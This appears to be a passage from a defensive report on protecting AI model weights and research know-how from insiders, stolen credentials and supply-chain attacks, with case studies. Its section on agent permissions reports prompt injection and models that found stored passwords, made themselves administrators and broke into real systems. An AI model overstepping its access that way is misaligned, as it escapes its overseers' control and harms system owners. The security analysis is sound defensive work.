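Axelsson (2000) used the same numbers for a medical test. If 1 person in 10,000 has a disease and the test is 99 per cent accurate, someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of having it. People tend to overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. An earlier version of the paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999), concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in an intrusion detector's performance.

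For the weight store, raising the detection rate from 99 to 100 per cent would still leave only about 1 alarm in 100 real. To make half the alarms real, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, wrote that people in the field still did not clearly understand how low a "low" false alarm rate has to be. The data-mining detectors of around 2000 could not get their false alarm rate below 1 in 1,000. At that rate, 9 per cent of the weight store's alarms would be real.

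Practitioners have met the same problem. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands. Its developers found far more false alarms than they had expected and traced this to the base rate. They chose to have analysts sift through the false alarms rather than adjust the detector further and risk missing attacks. But Chismon recommends hard limits on false alarms when a team decides whether to adopt a detection rule, and Muller warns that too many false alarms lead to fatigue and missed threats.

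The better advice depends on the number of requests. At 15 minutes each, the weight store's 404 alarms would take about 100 hours a month to investigate. That is a reasonable amount of work to protect a model that cost $100 million, especially since the alarm narrows the search from 40,000 requests to 404 and misses almost none of the malicious ones. At the same rate, a public service with 100 million requests a month would get about a million false alarms, too many to investigate.

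Requiring a second signal before raising an alarm can also help. If that signal has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, about four real alarms and four false ones would remain. But the errors may not be independent. A researcher with a deadline may work at midnight and also run an unusually large number of tests, which would set off alarms for both the hour and the volume.

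### Decoys

A honeypot avoids much of the base-rate problem because hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to touch it. RAND's example is a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee is permitted to use. The system alerts the security team if anyone opens the files. If one intruder and two lost employees open them in a year, 1 in 3 alerts is real, compared with about 1 in 100 for the anomaly alarm.

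But if nobody opens the fake files, the developer learns little. There may have been no intruder, or the intruder may have gone straight to the real weights, as an insider who already knows where they are could do. RAND includes honeypots at SL3 but notes that many experts believe they are ineffective.

The NCSC has been testing decoys with 121 UK organisations and 14 suppliers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*, the NCSC warns in its early findings that badly configured decoys can miss threats, create a false sense of security and even give attackers a way into the network. It also found that measuring what the decoys achieve is not always easy.

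A red team can supply one such measure if the developer doesn't tell it about the decoys. The developer can then record how many exercises triggered a decoy and whether that happened before the team reached the real weights. The NCSC also found some evidence in its trial that attackers become less confident when they know a company uses decoys, but 90 per cent of the organisations preferred not to advertise theirs.

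### Measuring exposure

The developer can also measure how much an intruder could do and for how long. It controls most of these conditions, unlike the number of attacks. The figures below are invented, except for RAND's ceiling.

| Measure | The developer's result | How the result could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| People who can copy the final weights | 40; RAND's SL3 ceiling is 20 | Several people may share one account |
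| Unused permissions to copy | 31 of 40 unused in the past 90 days | Some people need access only in emergencies |
| Lifetime of a session token | 30 days | Software may renew tokens automatically |
| Time to revoke access | Usually 1 hour, but once 30 days | An average hides the slow case |
| Time to detect an intruder | 45 of 60 test intrusions found within a day | The other 15 have no detection time |

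Based on the first two rows, permissions that expire after the task look like an easy improvement. Forty people with a permanent permission have 3,600 person-days of access every 90 days. If only nine of them copied the weights, and each needed four days, expiring permissions would reduce this to 36 person-days. A thief who took over a serving engineer's account on a random day would then have a 1 per cent chance of finding the permission active. The developer could keep a few emergency permissions that need a second person's approval.

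A shorter token lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen token, even if nobody notices the theft and revokes the token. A token stolen at a random time stays valid for half its lifetime on average, which is 15 days for a 30-day token and four hours for an eight-hour one.

Averages can hide the worst failures. If the developer takes an hour to end access for each of 19 people but forgets a twentieth for 30 days, the median delay is one hour and the mean is 37 hours. Readers couldn't tell from either figure that one person kept access for a month, so the developer should also report the longest delay. Similarly, an average detection time for the 45 intrusions that defenders found would leave out the 15 they missed, whereas "75 per cent found within a day" is a percentage of all 60.

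Published benchmarks give numbers for some of these measures but not others. RAND sets ceilings on access. It also asks security staff at SL2 to remove unnecessary permissions "frequently", but it doesn't specify an interval for this or for the renewals at SL3. It does give example deadlines for developers to install security updates. At SL2, these are seven days for personal devices and 21 days for the systems that run the company's services. At SL3, they fall to two and seven days for critical updates.

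Schroeder and colleagues similarly prefer the average time to repair a known flaw over the number of flaws repaired in a year. They also give a hypothetical example in which 2 per cent of authorised accounts belong to former employees. At a company with 800 accounts, that would mean 16 former employees might still be able to log in.

According to Chismon, the only measure worth reporting from a security operations centre is the time it takes to detect and respond to attacks. A developer protecting model weights should compare that time with how long a thief needs to copy them. Over an unrestricted one-gigabit-per-second connection, copying a 1 TB model takes about 2.2 hours, so detecting the theft after a day is too late. Through an interface limited to 400 KB an hour, a thief could take less than 0.03 per cent of the model in a month, so a team that needed three weeks to notice would still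 have time to stop the theft.

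## Insiders who already have permission

An engineer who copies the final weights to a private drive may use the same account and permission as for a routine delivery to a server, so the log records another permitted copy. In their RAND report on algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count such a transfer as unauthorised even if the insider was allowed to read the information. Insiders are refused mainly when they try something outside their role, so a patient one can avoid most refusals by taking only what the job gives access to.

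### Careless, disgruntled, recruited and planted employees

A careless employee who means no harm might explain a training method too fully at a conference, or to a friendly stranger who asks good questions. The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted consistently ranked attacks on people above technical ones, and rated them highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. This is the opinion of a small panel, but incident counts would be a poor substitute because nobody records such conversations.

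Disgruntled employees may want to embarrass the company or take its work to a rival. RAND's benchmark includes protected channels for whistleblowers from the second security level upwards, which could give someone with a legitimate complaint an alternative to leaking documents.

Recruited employees work for an outsider who has offered them money or a better job, or blackmailed them. In *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, U.S. prosecutors accused two Twitter employees of giving Saudi officials private information about users, including critics of the Saudi government. Recruiters can also hide whom they work for. An engineer who would never help a foreign intelligence service might accept a fee to answer a consultant's questions, believing the client is an investment fund.

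Planted employees apply for the job to steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider them hard to detect and recommend limiting what any one employee can access.

The access control system records only actions, not the motives that define these four categories, so the same download could come from an insider in any of them or from someone doing their job.

### The theft from Google

On 29 January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the stolen documents described the hardware and software that Google uses to train and run its models: the design of its own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, a specialised network card, and the software that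 joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The department did not mention model weights.

The evidence at trial gave this order of events:

| Date | What Ding did |
|---|---|
| May 2022 to April 2023 | Uploaded more than 2,000 pages from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account |
| June 2022 | Discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young company in China |
| Early 2023 | Was founding his own AI company in China and acting as its chief executive |
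| Late 2023 | Applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai |
| December 2023 | Downloaded the documents to his own computer, less than two weeks before resigning |

He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. The evidence also showed that he intended to help two organisations controlled by the Chinese government. He doesn't fit neatly into the four categories because he began copying around the time he was discussing a job elsewhere, then went into business for himself.

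Two thousand pages in about 11 months is roughly six a day. An engineer could easily read that much for work, so an alarm for unusually large downloads would probably not have gone off. The text is also tiny compared with model weights. At 3,000 characters a page, it comes to about 6 MB, which would pass through RAND's 400 KB-an-hour connection in 15 hours.

The destination of Ding's uploads was more suspicious than their volume, because few employees have a good reason to send confidential designs to a personal account. But the account was on Google's own cloud service, so a rule against uploads to other companies' clouds would have allowed them. To catch them, Google would have needed software that could tell a personal account from a corporate one on the same service.

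The Justice Department did not explain in its announcement of the verdict how Google discovered the theft. Ding still worked at Google eight months after his last upload, and the department announced his arrest in March 2024, 22 months after his first upload. Prosecutors charged him with four counts of theft of trade secrets and added the espionage charges in February 2025. Each theft count carries up to 10 years in prison and each espionage count up to 15. The judge had not yet sentenced him when the department announced the verdict.

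### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined the company in July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has yet tested the account that follows.

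According to the complaint, executives often used that room to discuss unpublished research and the company's dealings with governments, and Alfozan was not authorized to enter it or attend meetings there. Security cameras recorded him nearby on several dates. The Tribune's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder* adds that he allegedly used a productivity tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars, the whereabouts of senior staff and meetings with outside partners. In November, The Indian Express carried a Reuters investigation that cited a court filing and reported that he had also used an AI tool meant for employees and found internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers.

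If the allegations are true, these searches may not have caused any refusals. Many companies let all staff see room bookings and colleagues' calendars. Each search result is harmless by itself, but someone can combine several to work out which room to bug and when. The recorder then collected spoken words, which file permissions don't protect.

Prosecutors allege in a court memorandum that a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly urged Alfozan to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. He allegedly agreed but wanted to wait until his OpenAI shares vested. Agents arrested him three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket.

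By late November, the case looked less like espionage. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that prosecutors were "not aware of any" evidence that the engineer had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. The judge granted him bail on 24 November. At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one device, including dozens from meetings at OpenAI, and trade-secret material on his computer. As an engineer, he may have had a legitimate reason to hold that material. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, although the defence plans to ask for a delay.

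Several former employees told Reuters that the discovery did not surprise them. Five people familiar with the company's practices said that OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one does not contain the weights or other critical details of its models. Both accounts may be accurate, because the employees described research know-how and the company's strongest assurance was about weights.

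OpenAI has since announced more security work, including rewards of up to $172,000 for people who report exceptional flaws, according to the announcement quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. The rewards should help against hackers, but they do little about an employee who uses the systems as designed.

No employee is publicly known to have stolen a developer's weights. The closest case is probably the 2023 LLaMA leak, which began with approved researchers outside Meta. The lack of cases is weak evidence that insiders have not tried, because Ding's copying went on for most of a year and a company that discovered such a theft might prefer not to announce it.

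### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

Both prosecutions concern know-how, as does the report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. An algorithmic insight might be a way to clean training data, a change to a model's architecture or a trick for running the model faster.

| | Weights | Insights |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Up to terabytes | Sometimes a few sentences |
| Location | Central servers | Code, documents, chat messages and people's memories |
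| Who needs them | Mostly people who can work through an interface | Often whole teams of researchers and engineers |
| What a thief gains | A working model at once | The ability to build better models, given enough chips, data and skill |

RAND's second security level for weights bans them from laptops, which removes a whole class of attacks, but a developer can't do the same for ideas. Six attacks in the new report were not on RAND's earlier list. They include reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing information out of an employee in conversation, and learning it from a former employee, none of which requires the thief to log in.

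A developer's most valuable ideas may also be easy to take. The transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, rests on a compact idea, and experts at RAND's workshop thought that something like it could leak in an overheard phone call. Outsiders may also work out some insights from a product's behaviour or speed.

A stolen idea is useless to someone who lacks the computing power to apply it, unless they can sell it to someone who has enough. It also loses value over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023 which found that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. An idea that halves the computing needed is therefore worth about eight months of ordinary progress. If rivals are likely to find it independently within months, a developer has little reason to reorganise the company around protecting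 it.

### Compartments

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing sensitive ideas among groups. At their second level, staff informally limit sensitive research to the teams that need it. At the third, the company defines each compartment, lists its members, gives it a codeword and uses the access control system to enforce the boundary. At the fourth, the operating system stops even a privileged user in one compartment from reading files in another, and each compartment is encrypted separately. At the fifth, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

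Suppose the hypothetical developer's 200 researchers know 20 valuable secrets, and each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of betraying everything they know. The chance of at least one betrayal is 18 per cent, as calculated earlier for people with access to the weights. Compartments do not change that figure, but they reduce the damage:

- If everyone knows everything, the expected loss is 200 × 0.001 × 20 = 4 secrets a year, counting a secret again each time someone betrays it.
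- With five compartments of 40 people, each holding four secrets, it is 200 × 0.001 × 4 = 0.8.
- If 10 of the researchers lead projects that span all five compartments, it is (190 × 0.001 × 4) + (10 × 0.001 × 20) = 0.96.

In the last case, 5 per cent of the researchers account for about a fifth of the expected loss. Executives are in the same position, so their conference room is an attractive target for a hidden recorder. The calculation also assumes that people don't share information across the boundaries in casual conversation, such as at lunch.

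Separation of duties works better for rare actions than for routine reading. Requiring a second person's approval makes sense before someone copies the weights or deletes a log, because both are rare. Ding took roughly six pages a day, and no company could ask a colleague to approve every page an engineer opens. At its fourth level, RAND does suggest that people access the most sensitive insights in pairs or teams. It also recommends compulsory holidays and job rotation, so that a substitute may notice something the usual employee has been hiding. A substitute would catch a fraud that needs daily attention, but probably not files already copied to a private account.

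### Vetting and monitoring

RAND's benchmark for ideas adds screening of new employees at the third level and government-style clearances, or an equivalent, at the fifth. A check before hiring can reveal a false identity or a criminal record, but not offers an employee will receive later. Ding discussed the Chinese company's job while already working at Google. CBS News reported that Alfozan had no criminal record and had been a permanent resident of the United States since 2020. The government's June order against foreign users of Anthropic's models would not have covered permanent residents.

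High pay is not a reliable safeguard either. Alfozan earned $385,000 a year and had received a $2.2 million share grant. If prosecutors are right about his messages, the shares gave him a reason to stay at OpenAI while planning to leave for a rival project.

Some companies monitor what people do after they log on. "User and entity behaviour analytics" software learns each person's usual pattern and flags departures from it, while data-loss-prevention software looks for confidential material leaving the company's systems. RAND's security levels include both from the third level up, along with controls on copying text and capturing screens. If someone steals a little every day from the start, behaviour analytics can treat the theft as part of that person's usual pattern. Data-loss-prevention software can miss information that the thief has photographed, retyped or memorised.

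False alarms are also worse when the suspect is a colleague. Suppose an automated monthly check of the developer's 800 staff wrongly flags 2 per cent of the innocent ones, independently each time. An innocent employee has a 78 per cent chance (0.98¹²) of going a year without being flagged, so about 170 people would come under suspicion at least once a year, though there may be only one thief or none. The company can reduce the harm by having a few trained reviewers check alarms discreetly before anyone speaks to the employee or a manager.

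Monitoring unusual transfers by everyone would be fairer than concentrating on staff from particular countries, and harder for a recruiter to avoid. Ding is Chinese and Alfozan is Saudi, but if 100 of the 800 came from such countries and one of them was a thief, a company that concentrated on those 100 would be investigating 99 innocent people and neglecting the other 700.

A canary trap can identify the source of a leak. The company plants small differences in each person's copy of a document and checks which version leaked. Ten details with two wordings each give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, enough for all 800 staff. RAND lists this technique at its fourth level. The trap works only if the company sees the leaked text, and a thief can defeat it by passing on a summary.

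### Search tools that respect permissions

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal AI tools, such as coding assistants, may show restricted material to people not permitted to open it. This can happen if the assistant has its own account with access to everything and answers anyone who asks. The solution is to filter results by the permissions of the person asking, as described earlier for retrieval.

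Even a tool that does this perfectly makes broad permissions more dangerous. Reuters' sources said that OpenAI's shared repository was so dense and complicated that it may once have deterred attackers, but AI agents can now sift through it. A person who reads 50 documents a day needs 200 days to read 10,000, while an agent that reads one a second needs less than three hours. The company's rules could correctly allow every one of the agent's requests. Permissions that seemed tolerable when nobody had time to use them all therefore need review.

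Search tools also leave useful evidence. The complaint against Alfozan relies partly on questions he allegedly typed. A security team could look for similar patterns before a theft, such as an engineer repeatedly asking where executives will meet, but many innocent questions would also match, especially from people who organise events.

### When an employee leaves

Using a former employee's access is one of the attacks that RAND's experts thought even an amateur could carry out, because companies forget to close accounts. Ending access on an employee's last day is easy and worth doing, but it would not have recovered Google's documents, which Ding had already moved to his personal account.

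A developer should therefore also review what a departing employee has transferred. Ding resigned about eight months after his last upload, so a review of the previous 90 days would have missed all the uploads. It might have caught the December download, but only if Google could see activity in his private account. To cover every upload, the review would have had to go back about 19 months, and Google would have had to keep its logs that long.

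A company cannot delete what a former researcher remembers. A confidentiality agreement gives it a legal claim if the researcher uses a secret elsewhere, but the company must first find out, and then prove that the new employer did not discover the idea independently.

### What secrecy costs

RAND's first two levels for protecting ideas mostly involve ordinary good practice, such as encrypted devices and proper exit procedures. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these levels to impose little burden. The third begins to slow people down. At the fourth, employees may have to report relationships, get approval for social media posts and follow strict rules on foreign travel. The fifth rules out working on protected ideas from home and may require living quarters on site.

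RAND's experts disagreed about whether strong security measures are worth it, though both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that the measures would be expensive. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered shielded rooms and soundproofing essential against hostile states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were necessary or good value. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which ideas justify the higher levels.

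Compartments also restrict who can help whom. The hypothetical developer's 200 researchers form 19,900 possible pairs, but five compartments of 40 leave only 3,900 pairs who may discuss all their work. Most useful conversations probably take place within a team, so the loss is smaller than the 80 per cent fall in pairs suggests. Still, a researcher who has tried an idea that failed may be unable to warn a colleague in another compartment. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a relatively open research culture, partly to attract staff who are used to universities.

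Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so tense. In 2023, however, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, warned in an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology.

A rough calculation shows why reasonable people might disagree about whether to use compartments. Suppose compartments slow the developer's research by 10 per cent, so that it loses 1.2 months of progress a year. If the computing needed for a given result halves every eight months, making up the loss takes 2^(1.2 ÷ 8) ≈ 1.11 times as much computing. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on training, the extra computing costs about $110 million. Wasting 10 per cent of the salaries of 200 researchers, each paid $385,000, adds less than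 $8 million.

Suppose that a betrayal would advance a rival by eight months, and that the developer values this at $500 million, half its computing budget. With an 18 per cent chance of a betrayal each year, even compartments that prevented all the damage would save only about $90 million a year, so DePue would be right. If each researcher had a two-in-a-thousand chance of betraying the company, the yearly chance would be 33 per cent and the saving about $165 million, so Aschenbrenner would be right. Nobody knows the chance per researcher to within a factor of two. The calculation also leaves out the harm to the public if a stolen method makes dangerous capabilities easier to build. A company has less reason than a government to count that harm.

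OpenAI has recently shifted some effort from other work to security. One of Reuters' sources said that in August, before anyone found the recorder, the executive leading a new security initiative reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to it.

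## Stolen and shared credentials

An outsider can get an employee's access without recruiting that employee. A working login for the employee's account opens the same files, because the access control system applies its rules to the account and cannot identify the person using it.

Suppose a person u presents a credential c to ask for a file o. The system looks up a(c), the owner of the account to which the credential belongs, and calculates

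decision = policy(a(c), o, circumstances).

The company wants to apply its access policy to the person making the request, but the system applies it to the owner of the account. The two decisions are certain to match only when these are the same person, and the credential is usually the main evidence that they are. Even a faultless policy, tested against every role and file, can therefore let in the wrong person, and the count of blocked attempts will not include that access.

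Credential sharing is harder to stop than credential theft. An engineer whose password was stolen will report a login from an unfamiliar city, but one who lends a login on purpose will approve the prompt on their phone, press the hardware key when asked and ignore the warning email.

### Passwords and sessions

Attackers often steal passwords through fake login pages, or get them from leaks at other sites where people used the same password. A code from a text message or an app is a weak second factor against fake pages, because the victim types in the code too, and the attacker's software can pass the password and code to the real site before the code expires.

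Hardware keys prevent this by tying each login to a web address. When an engineer registers a key with a site, the key creates two mathematically related numbers, keeps the private one and gives the site the public one. Each login then works like this:

1. The site sends a random number.
2. The browser adds the address of the page that the engineer is actually visiting.
3. The key signs both with the private number it created for that address.
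4. The site checks the signature with the public number.

A fake page has a different address from the real one, and the key has no private number for that address, so even an engineer who is completely fooled has nothing useful to give away.

After a user logs in, the site gives the browser a session token so that they don't have to log in again for every page. Anyone who copies the token can continue the session without the password or the hardware key. Malware can take the token from the browser's files, and badly written software may write it into a log.

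A developer can make a copied token useless by binding it to a device. The device's security chip holds a private key, and the server accepts the token only with a fresh signature from that chip. Malware that stays on the device can still send requests from it, so binding doesn't stop a thief who controls the device. RAND's rule that staff use the hardware key again for each sensitive interaction partly closes this gap, because a thief with only a session token could not open the weights.

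### Keys for programs

A program that runs unattended can't use a hardware key that someone has to press, so it usually identifies itself with an API key, which may work from any computer until someone deletes it. Programmers leak these keys by leaving them in code they later publish, or by pasting them into notebooks and chat messages. Removing a key from the latest version of the code does not help much, because code-management software keeps the earlier versions.

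GitGuardian, which scans public code for leaked credentials, found 23.8 million new ones on GitHub in 2024, for services of every kind. It also found that 70 per cent of those leaked in 2022 still worked. In late 2023, the security company Lasso found 1,681 working tokens for Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models and datasets. Of these, 655 let their holders change files as well as read them, so a thief could have tampered with models or training data that other people download.

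The lifetime of a key matters as much as the number of leaks:

usable leaked keys at any time = leaks per year × average years each leaked key keeps working.

If the hypothetical developer leaks six keys a year and each works for another two years, an average of 12 leaked keys are usable at any time. If every key expires within a day, the average falls below 0.02. Cloud platforms can also issue a program a new token about every hour, so that it doesn't need to store a permanent key. An automated thief can still misuse a credential within an hour, so it should also have a spending limit and permission for only the models that the program uses.

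Stolen keys for AI services have a resale market. In 2024, the security company Sysdig described thieves who used stolen cloud credentials to run language models at their victims' expense, and estimated that the bill could exceed $46,000 a day. The thieves apparently planned to sell access through their own server, which would pass on buyers' questions without revealing the credentials. In a lawsuit made public in January 2025, Microsoft accused another group of collecting its customers' API keys and reselling access to its image-generating service. Buyers in such a scheme may never learn whose account they are using, and to the developer their combined activity looks like unusually heavy use by one customer.

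### The poisoned library and the Mercor breach

LiteLLM is a free library for connecting applications to AI services. Its automated publishing system checked for security flaws with a scanner called Trivy, which attackers had compromised. Red Sky Alliance reports that in March 2026 a group known as TeamPCP used the compromised scanner to steal the LiteLLM maintainer's credentials for PyPI, the public site from which programmers download Python software.

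Those credentials let the group publish under LiteLLM's name, and PyPI accepted the uploads because the account had permission to release new versions. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), two poisoned versions went online on 24 March, starting at 10:39 UTC, and stayed up for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. Red Sky Alliance reports that they were up for about three hours. The next day, Schaumann (2026) warned other programmers in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* that the code stole credentials and installed a backdoor, a hidden way to get back in.

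The poisoned versions of LiteLLM could do a lot of damage in 40 minutes, because programmers and automated systems download the software millions of times a day. At three million downloads a day, an average 40 minutes would bring about 83,000, though not all of them would have fetched the new versions. Customers who used LiteLLM's official packaged server were not affected, because that package specified exact versions of the software it needed. In a later update, LiteLLM (2026) reported that it had worked with PyPI to delete the poisoned versions by 16:00 UTC and had found no sign of tampering in the last 20 versions. Deleting the software did not cancel any credentials it had already collected, so each affected company had to replace its own.

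One of those companies was Mercor, a start-up valued at $10 billion that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack on LiteLLM (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Lapsus$, an extortion gang with a history of stealing logins, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes from Mercor, including source code and database records.

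Mercor did not explain how the gang got in. The obvious explanation is that it used credentials collected by the poisoned library. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* states that Lapsus$ used the LiteLLM compromise, but Nolan found the connection unclear at the time. The reported size of the theft comes from the gang itself. If that figure is accurate, Mercor had no effective limit on how much data could leave its systems.

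The breach was serious for Mercor's customers because a supplier of training data learns what its customers want their models to do. An AI company that protects its own data store well can still lose the same information through a supplier. Nolan mentions unconfirmed reports that the intruders had exposed customers' datasets and details of secret AI projects. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that Meta had suspended its work with Mercor, that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating, and that a class action concerned more than 40,000 people.

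### Unauthorised users of Mythos Preview

The Mercor data soon helped a different group reach a restricted model. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access the same day, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported two weeks later. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that this person backed up the account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

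According to a longer extract that Slashdot published under the same title, the group belonged to a Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased models, partly with bots that search GitHub and other sites for details that companies have left exposed. One person had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software through contract work for a company that evaluates the models. The group made an educated guess about where Mythos Preview was online, based on the format Anthropic had used for other models. The Mercor breach had revealed such details.

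What was stolen was therefore information about locations, which other hackers had taken from Mercor. The group guessed the model's location. Nobody has reported that the Discord group stole a login. The contractor had genuine access and apparently shared it with people who had no permission. The published accounts do not explain how those people got in, but they may have used the contractor's login themselves or sent their questions through a session that the contractor had opened.

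The system should have refused a guess like that. If a location consists of a name, a version number and a date, and there are ten plausible names, five versions and 60 dates, a program that tries one combination a second will find the right one within 50 minutes. Developers cannot treat such a location as a secret, so the system has to check whether each account may use the model requested. Since a correct guess was enough, the evidence suggests that the contractor's permission covered whatever models were available in the vendor's environment and did not list them by name. The source's claim that the group could use many other unreleased Anthropic models supports this explanation, but Anthropic has not confirmed the explanation.

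If this description is correct, the incident involved both a shared credential and an overly broad permission. Even if the contractor had never told anyone else, the system would still have let one person use a model that Anthropic meant to restrict.

The group avoided cybersecurity questions and gave the model tasks like building simple websites, so that Anthropic would not notice. A monitoring system that looked for dangerous requests would have found nothing. Comparing the accounts that used Mythos Preview with the list of approved organisations might have caught them on the first day, unless the vendor was itself approved to test the model. In that case, Anthropic would have needed to know which of the vendor's workers were assigned to test it.

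Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, quoted David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security. Lindner thought that thousands of people probably had access through the approved companies and that a leak "was bound to happen". A simple calculation supports this over a long enough period. If 2,000 people have access and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of sharing or losing it, the chance of at least one failure is about 86 per cent in a year but only about half a per cent on the first day. A leak on launch day therefore looks more like a weakness in one route, which enthusiasts were already searching for, than bad luck among thousands of careful users.

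The Discord group included a member who had permission to access the model, so the group's access does not support Lindner's further inference that China must already have breached it. A state could, however, recruit or hack such a person too.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that the company had so far detected no breach beyond the vendor's environment and no compromise of its own systems. Anthropic made that statement a day after the story appeared, when the group reportedly still had access. The company does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation, so it is unclear how many people used the model, what else they reached and when their access ended.

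None of the reports suggests that the group obtained the weights, so Anthropic could end its use of the model by closing an account.

### Accounts in false names

Some users don't need to steal or borrow a login because they can open an account under an invented name. The credential correctly confirms that the user is the person who signed up, but the name, company or country on record is false, so any rule that relies on those details produces the wrong result.

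In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities by distillation. The accounts had exchanged more than 16 million messages and answers with Claude. Anthropic had the account records, but it competes with the companies it accused, and nobody outside Anthropic could examine the records.

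Those totals average about 670 exchanges per account, no more than an ordinary programmer might have in a few weeks. A usage limit low enough to stop these accounts would also stop many honest customers. Anthropic had to look for accounts with similar behavior, such as sharing payment details or sending similar questions at the same times. It described one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests, which makes such patterns harder to find.

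Checking identity documents makes each false account more expensive. If a convincing forged or borrowed identity cost $20, an invented but plausible price, 24,000 accounts would cost $480,000. That would deter many criminals but perhaps not a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training. Requiring documents from everyone would also burden millions of customers who only want help with an email, which is a good reason to reserve the strictest checks for the most dangerous models.

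### The permissions of AI agents

An AI agent often needs credentials to read files, run code or use a company's software. The easiest arrangement is to run the agent under its user's account, which gives it all of that person's permissions. If a serving engineer at the hypothetical developer asks an agent to find out why the model is responding slowly, the agent also has permission to copy the final weights, which the job does not require.

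Agents can expose or misuse credentials in ways that ordinary programs don't. An agent that reads a settings file may copy an API key from it into a report. An agent that follows instructions hidden in a web page, a technique called prompt injection, will act for a stranger with its user's permissions. An agent may also use a credential that nobody meant to give it. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes a test in which an early model found a stored password and used it to become an administrator of another organisation's system.

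A safer system calculates the agent's permissions separately for each task:

permissions(agent) = permissions(user) ∩ permissions(task).

An agent should get only the permissions that its user holds and its task requires. If an engineer who may run and copy the weights asks an agent to diagnose a slow server, the agent may only run them, because the task doesn't require copying. This rule also stops a powerful agent from exceeding the permissions of a junior employee who uses it. If the agent starts other agents, none should get more permissions than the agent that started it.

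The agent does not need to see its credential. It can send a request to a separate program, which checks that the request belongs to the task, adds the credential and forwards the request. The agent then cannot reveal the credential in a report or take it elsewhere. Anyone who tricks the agent can still misuse the actions it is permitted to take, so deleting data or changing access rules should require a person's approval.

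Access limits apply only to systems that enforce them. If someone leaves a password in a readable file on another server, an agent that finds it can do whatever the password allows, regardless of its assigned task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which its models broke into real systems, and attributes them partly to a faulty setting in an outside company's test environment that left the models connected to the internet. The company described the break-ins as both a failure of operational security and a problem with how the models pursue narrow goals. Cutting the internet connection would have prevented them even if the models had behaved the same way.

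### What each defence would have stopped

Most of these defences protect against copying a credential, and several of the incidents involved something else.

| Defence | Where it would probably have helped | Where it would have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware keys | Logins stolen through fake pages, a method Lapsus$ has used elsewhere | Mythos Preview, because the contractor could log in normally |
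| Credentials bound to a device | API keys published by mistake | Malicious code that runs on the device itself, as the poisoned LiteLLM did |
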